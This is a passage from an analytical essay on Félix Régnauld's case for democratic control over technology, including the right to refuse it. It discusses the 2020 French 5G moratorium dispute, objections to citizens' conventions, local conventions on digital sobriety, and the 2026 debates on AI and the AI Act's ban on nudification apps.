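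His question about withdrawal is uncomfortably close to Gat's, because in both cases somebody has a project and wonders how the public will react. A page later he calls for reducing "what must be" reduced and giving the rest social purposes that people have explicitly deliberated. Taken literally, this means the public deliberates only about the rest. He probably doesn't mean this, because in the same passage he demands democratic control over the design of technology and names unions, public services and local authorities as places to pursue it. But if people must be able to refuse a technology, as premise 3 requires, they must also be able to refuse its removal.

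Pesticides show how hard this can be. Gendron and colleagues found that the wider public approved of reducing their use, while many farmers, who faced higher costs and foreign competition, did not. After large protests by farmers in 2024, the government suspended its reduction plan in January 2025. People could depend on a digital service as much as these farmers depend on pesticides, and be much less able to organise.

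Régnauld could reply that nobody asked the public before these technologies arrived, so withdrawing them only gives back a choice people should have had. This is a good answer to a company that complains about losing its market, but a weaker one to someone who has since built a working life around the tool. That person may not have been asked about its arrival, but this doesn't mean they consent to its removal. Barbier, in *L'épreuve d'acceptabilité sociale, ou la composition disputée du collectif*, keeps the term "social acceptability" but argues that the burden can't fall only on a reluctant public that needs educating. If that holds for people promoting a technology, it should also hold for people promoting its withdrawal, who would have to be ready to change their plans as well as explain them.

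Régnauld proposes a right not to digitise, and to reverse the digitisation of some activities. The effect on people who prefer digital services depends on how this right is applied. A town hall can keep a counter open for people who dislike its website without taking anything away from those who prefer it. But if the town closed the website and then commissioned a study of how to get residents to accept the change, it would deserve the same criticism as the promoters of Linky.

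## Citizens' conventions and the power to refuse a technology

A citizens' convention (*convention citoyenne*) is a group of citizens, usually drawn by lot, who study a public question and make proposals. An authority such as a town can hold one before it decides, instead of guessing what its residents will tolerate. The authority sets the question and says what it will do with the proposals. Over several sessions, the members question experts and debate with each other, while facilitators keep the discussion fair, and then they agree on their proposals. The authority then decides how to respond. French law doesn't oblige it to follow the proposals, so much depends on what it promised and whether it keeps its word.

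Régnauld thinks well of such formats. In his 2020 interview with Alternatives Économiques, he said debates between experts, politicians, industry and citizens tend to hold back conspiracy theories and raise the level of discussion. But premises 2 and 3 also require that people be able to say "no" before deployment. The French dispute over 5G tested both premises.

### The 5G moratorium

The 150 members of the climate convention, drawn by lot, had to find fair ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. In June 2020 they called for a moratorium on 5G until its effects on health and climate had been assessed. In *La 5G coûte que coûte, au mépris de la démocratie ?*, a written question to the prime minister, François Ruffin puts the vote in favour at 98%. The members saw no real use in moving from 4G to 5G, and they wanted the state to compare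 5G with fibre before it granted licences.

On 29 June President Macron promised to take up all but three of the convention's proposals, and the moratorium was not one of the three. The ministers for ecology and health then asked the prime minister to wait for a study by Anses, the French health and safety agency, due by the end of March 2021. Even Martin Bouygues, a long-standing mobile operator, said 5G was far from mature and wanted the state to delay allocating the frequencies by a few months.

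In September Macron said he did not believe that the "Amish model" would solve today's ecological problems, and that 5G's opponents wanted to go back to the oil lamp. Régnauld replied that such contempt hardens opposition and would probably only bring the president more burnt antennas. The government kept 29 September as the date for the spectrum auction, where operators bid for the right to use radio frequencies. Ruffin's question appeared in the official journal the same day. It lapsed in June 2022, when the parliamentary term ended.

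Ruffin was an opposition MP making a case, but Alternatives Économiques confirms the most important point, that 5G was not among Macron's three exceptions. In Régnauld's view, the democratic work had been done and the president had dismissed it. A defender of the government could say that 150 people with the whole economy to consider can't have spent long on mobile networks. That may well be true, but it favours waiting for the study over holding the auction before it was ready.

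The demand for a say in technology is much older than 5G. Régnauld began a September 2025 blog post with the anti-nuclear slogan "Nuclear power? No thanks!". In the introduction to *La sommation technologique*, which La Fabrique put online, he recalls a 1976 protest camp at Mépieu, near the future site of the Superphénix reactor. The campers' demands included a real democratic debate on the project. Several hundred riot police put down the protest, and four people went to hospital. By 2020 the state was organising the debate itself, but it was difficult to get it to act on the result.

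### An assembly with real powers

Régnauld concluded that France should have a permanent assembly of citizens drawn by lot, with real powers. He and Benayoun argue for one in their 2020 book. Permanence would help because a one-off convention disbands once it has reported, and its members then have to press the government as private individuals.

He didn't specify in the interview what powers the assembly should have. The mildest power that would have changed the outcome in 2020 is probably the power to suspend the auction until Anses had reported and Parliament had voted. A veto would be much stronger. It would let a small, randomly chosen group stop something that most voters want, and the voters couldn't remove that group at the next election.

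Some opponents of 5G wanted a referendum instead. Régnauld thought this a bad tool because it forces a yes or no on a complex subject, when there are several ways to deploy a network. He added that people were asking for one because they had no other option left. His objection fits a little awkwardly with premise 3, since a referendum does allow people to say no. It makes sense if "no" has to be one of the possible answers, but not the only alternative to "yes". A convention can answer "only in industrial areas" or "not before the study". But someone eventually has to turn that answer into a yes-or-no decision on whether an operator gets the frequencies.

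When the interviewer asked what would happen if France did without 5G, Régnauld said that nobody knew exactly and that this was more or less the forbidden question. He wanted people to ask it because it would make them think about limits, which societies already set for cloning and anti-personnel mines. He conceded that 5G is not on the same level. The concession matters because governments set those limits on things that most people find abhorrent, whereas a decision about 5G requires weighing a faster network against the electricity it uses.

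His other suggestion is more useful for that. He said France has to divide its carbon dioxide emissions by six by 2050, so the question should be whether and how 5G contributes to this. Even that is hard to answer, as his own example shows. Digital services make car-sharing easier, but car-sharing can also lead people to travel more.

### What citizens can know

Bortzmeyer thinks the solutions are the most interesting and trickiest part of the 2020 book. He objects to its test of whether a technology will favour authoritarian or democratic tendencies, because a technology's consequences often surprise even its makers and change over time. People debating the internet before its deployment might well not have foreseen what happened, and today's Facebook was not already implicit in the internet of the 1980s.

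Régnauld's later writing rather supports him. In the 2026 introduction, Régnauld looks back at the blogs and hopes of the 2000s internet and admits that one could believe, a little naively, that digital technology put liberal democracy's promises of transparency into practice. A convention that applied the book's test in 2000 could easily have judged the internet democratic.

Premise 3 makes the difficulty worse because it requires people to decide when they know least. If they wait until they know more, households and firms will already depend on the technology, and refusing it will be much harder. Technology researchers call this the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar who described it in 1980.

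Someone decides early even if citizens don't. Operators who bid for frequencies can't foresee all the consequences, and neither can the state that sells them. Bortzmeyer's objection is therefore a stronger reason to take small, reversible steps and review them later than to keep citizens out. This favours a permanent assembly over a single convention, because the assembly would still exist five years later. The objection also counts against any one-time verdict that a technology is "democratic".

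Bortzmeyer's second objection is that the book doesn't require people to learn about a technical subject before deciding on it, though he doesn't think they need to be professionals. He complains that people on both sides talked nonsense about 5G, and that politicians are no better informed than citizens. As an example of how not to proceed, he cites a poll in which pollsters asked the public whether chloroquine worked against Covid-19 without knowing what effort respondents had made to find out. He would presumably also object to Ruffin's appeal to polls showing a large majority against holding the auction.

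But he grants that citizens drawn by lot have the chance to learn about their subject. His objection therefore applies much more strongly to polls and referendums than to conventions, and it is a better reason to distrust a referendum than the one Régnauld gave.

The philosopher Adeline Barbin goes further in defending the public's competence. According to Deprez's review of her book, she criticises two common ways of dealing with the public. In the "deficit model", experts inform people they assume to be ignorant. In the consultation model, officials ask for opinions but still aim to make an innovation acceptable. The European Union's labels on genetically modified food belong to this second model. Shoppers can use the labels to avoid a product, but they have no way to say whether growing such crops was wise.

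Barbin wants citizens involved as early as possible, including in scientific research. They would help decide which goals researchers pursue, which topics they take up and which methods they may use, but not the results. She asks why a minority of scientists should set priorities that concern everybody, and points out that research is already under political management, as grant applicants know. The second point seems stronger, because if politics already shapes research, the remaining question is whose politics should do so.

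Her division of labour leaves plenty for experts to do, and the climate convention followed something like it. Its members asked the state to find out first whether 5G was safe, and did not claim to know themselves.

### Bellon's objection

In *Les Conventions citoyennes face à la démocratie*, André Bellon criticizes citizens' conventions on different grounds. Bellon, a former chair of the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee, leads an association that wants an elected assembly to write a new French constitution. He was responding to a January 2025 proposal by eleven MPs from five parliamentary groups to write citizens' conventions into the current constitution.

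Régnauld calls citizens' conventions a clever way to mobilise citizens without touching real political power. He also thinks that experts steer them, and mentions one organiser who was struck by how far the members ended up agreeing with the experts. He says conventions compete with universal suffrage, because their supporters present the result as the right one and scold Parliament if it doesn't follow. Nobody elected the members, and he doesn't think that resembling the population statistically makes them its political representatives.

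What happened with 5G matches his first complaint almost exactly. The second is harder to judge, because participants' views should move closer to the experts' whether they have heard good evidence or been manipulated by the organisers. One could try to tell the difference by giving two panels different experts and comparing their conclusions. The members of the climate convention, at least, didn't simply say what the government wanted to hear.

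Bellon's first and third complaints conflict. Conventions without power hardly threaten Parliament, and giving Régnauld's assembly real powers would answer the first complaint but invite the third. Letting the assembly suspend a technology while Parliament keeps the final decision might be a tolerable compromise. Bellon would probably still refuse it, since he objects to officially recognising people chosen by lot as representatives. But in 2020 the executive made the decision, over the objections of two of its own ministers, and forcing a vote in Parliament would have given elected representatives more say than they had.

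### Five towns discuss digital sobriety

Most conventions are much smaller than the one on climate. The CNRS, France's national research centre, supported five on "digital sobriety", or more restrained use of digital technology, in Grenoble, Lyon, Mouans-Sartoux, Veynes and Angers. Each had about twenty citizens and six sessions. A host organisation, such as a local authority, an association or a secondary school, first explained its worries about digital technology, what it had already done and what it wanted from the citizens. Researchers trained in facilitation then ran the sessions without the host, which returned at the end to hear the citizens' proposals.

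Keeping the host out of the room is a sensible precaution against the steering that Bellon fears. The framing is more of a problem, because the organisers decided beforehand that the citizens would discuss how to restrain digital technology. The word "sobriety" would not have seemed neutral to someone who wanted more public services online, just as a study of how to get people to accept Linky might not have seemed neutral to Gat's interviewees.

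Badin, Berthoud and colleagues (2026), in *Dispositif citoyen participatif pour déployer localement la sobriété numérique*, sort the proposals by theme. The largest group, with 14 proposals, aims to encourage new ways of imagining digital life by appealing to the emotions. There are seven proposals each on a retreat from digital technology for children and young adults, on regaining control of it, and on organisations that influence those around them. Four concern public spaces, and there were a few others. A town or a school could try many of these without anyone's permission, which may be why citizens proposed them.

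Some of these conventions had effects. Les Verdoyantes, a group of cultural institutions in Grenoble, obtained €100,000 from Ademe, the French environment agency, to carry out some proposals from its convention. One theatre, L'Hexagone, hired a designer who can also program, and hoped to stop using commercial software suites by September 2026. This is a real refusal, but the theatre was always free to stop using the software.

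Laurent Deslattes, who handles digital policy for the Grenoble authorities, admits that a local authority can't regulate digital practices, many of which are private, though he thinks it can set up a collective framework. Damien Delacoux, who took part in the Grenoble convention, complained that he needed a Gmail address to reach public services through the state's digital identity app, because he had to go through Google Play. After the convention he left social media and stopped using mobile data outside the house, but he had no control over the state's app.

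Françoise Berthoud, who led the project, thinks its most important result may be making digital technology a political subject again. She is judging her own work, but the claim is modest enough to believe. It meets premise 2 much better than premise 3.

### The 2026 proposals on AI

In November 2025 Régnauld announced on his blog an interview with the newspaper *La Croix*, under a title that describes artificial intelligence as a political question. In his new book, he proposes democratic control over the design of technology as the answer. Hors Série's page for a filmed interview with him, *Un technofascisme à la française* (2026), raises the practical question of which technologies society should abandon, slow down, transform or keep.

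In the introduction, Régnauld begins with unions and doesn't mention an assembly drawn by lot as a place to decide whether to refuse a technology. He writes that language models are already shifting tasks, speeding up work and changing who has power over whom, and that translators, designers and teachers are among the most active in opposing them. Union members can stop work, a power the climate convention lacked. But translators who refuse a tool are deciding partly for readers, who might have liked cheaper books.

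Régnauld wants public services and local authorities to inform the discussion of what people need and how they use technology. These bodies are closer to residents than a ministry is, but they don't always want to refuse a technology. He cites Bordeaux, where a green city hall supports an enormous data centre project.

The right not to digitise an activity, or to undo its digitisation, would help someone in Delacoux's position. If the state had to offer another way to reach its services, he wouldn't need a Google account. In 2020, Régnauld was already raising concerns about the difficulty of reaching public services that had moved entirely online. Of all his proposals, this right comes closest to a power to refuse that an ordinary person could use, and a legislature could probably write it into law without first resolving the debate over capitalism's future.

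He also calls for society to take over, under democratic control, the infrastructure that it can't leave to the market or to authoritarian powers. Democratic control is essential because public power over a technology doesn't guarantee that the public has chosen it. By his own account, the French state imposed 5G from above. Taking over infrastructure also faces a practical obstacle, since most of the AI systems in French data centres come from the United States, as he notes, and a city that owned a data centre would still not control the model running inside it.

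### Why a halt is not enough

Régnauld defended the climate convention's moratorium in 2020, but in 2026 he criticises people who want a halt or a moratorium on AI. The two positions are compatible because he now objects to a halt as the *only* solution. After a pause, the same investors would still have the same reasons to build. AgoraVox's *La course à l'abîme* (2026), a sympathetic reader's review, quotes his larger aim of dismantling the economic and political structures of power behind digitisation.

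He also doubts that refusal works by itself. Protesters can occupy the site of a giant irrigation reservoir, but digital infrastructure is scattered and harder to target politically. Activists counted about fifteen local campaigns against data centres in France in December 2025. He welcomes these campaigns but thinks they are insufficient, because they don't affect the decisions that make the data centres seem necessary.

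Supporters of a moratorium can reply, with good reason, that dismantling structures of power takes decades, while a pause could begin next year. It would give unions and local authorities time to build the institutions Régnauld wants before AI becomes impossible to withdraw. Some of the harm also doesn't depend on who owns the machines. Régnauld cites a forecast by the Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate, that European data centres' electricity use will rise from about 97 terawatt-hours in 2023 to between 165 and 200 in 2030, and between 290 and 369 in 2035. A data centre under democratic control would draw as much power as a private one of the same size. This strongly supports Allier and Lapière-Bourrély's case for bringing the critique back to the material side of technology. Régnauld's own call for reductions would surely mean halting some projects.

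He is also impatient with critics who say that AI doesn't work. He thinks people already use it so heavily that part of this criticism doesn't hold, and he expects these uses to become locked in even if a financial bubble bursts. He cites the researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra, who argues that calling language models "stochastic parrots", machines that recombine words without understanding them, has kept critics from seeing their social effects and delayed the political response.

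Heavy use is weak evidence that a system works well, since people also use bad software when their employer or phone gives them no alternative. But the systems do work well at many tasks, and Régnauld could have made this point more strongly. He also doesn't spell out that someone who opposes a system because it makes mistakes has no objection left once engineers fix them, just as removing the billboard's sensors ended the privacy complaint. A translator who objects to losing control over her work would still object if the machine translated perfectly. Régnauld rightly limits his point to "part of" the criticism, because a system that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits still deserves criticism.

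### A ban without a convention

The European Union recently refused a use of AI through ordinary legislation. *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, December 2026) announces a ban on apps that use AI to make nude images of people. The ban has applied since 2 December and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Legislators added it to the AI Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. Régnauld doesn't discuss the case in his introduction, and this report makes the connection to his argument.

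It shows that the public can have a power to refuse without a citizens' convention drawn by lot. Conventions don't appear in premises 2 and 3, so this doesn't refute the argument, but the case for a permanent assembly now has to rest on what legislatures do badly.

The ban on apps that undress people without their consent came after the apps were already in use, whereas under premise 3 the refusal must come before deployment. It was also an easy refusal, closer to landmines than to 5G, because very few people will defend such apps. The same amendment relaxed the rules on harder questions. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, companies can go on putting such systems into use without having to meet those duties.
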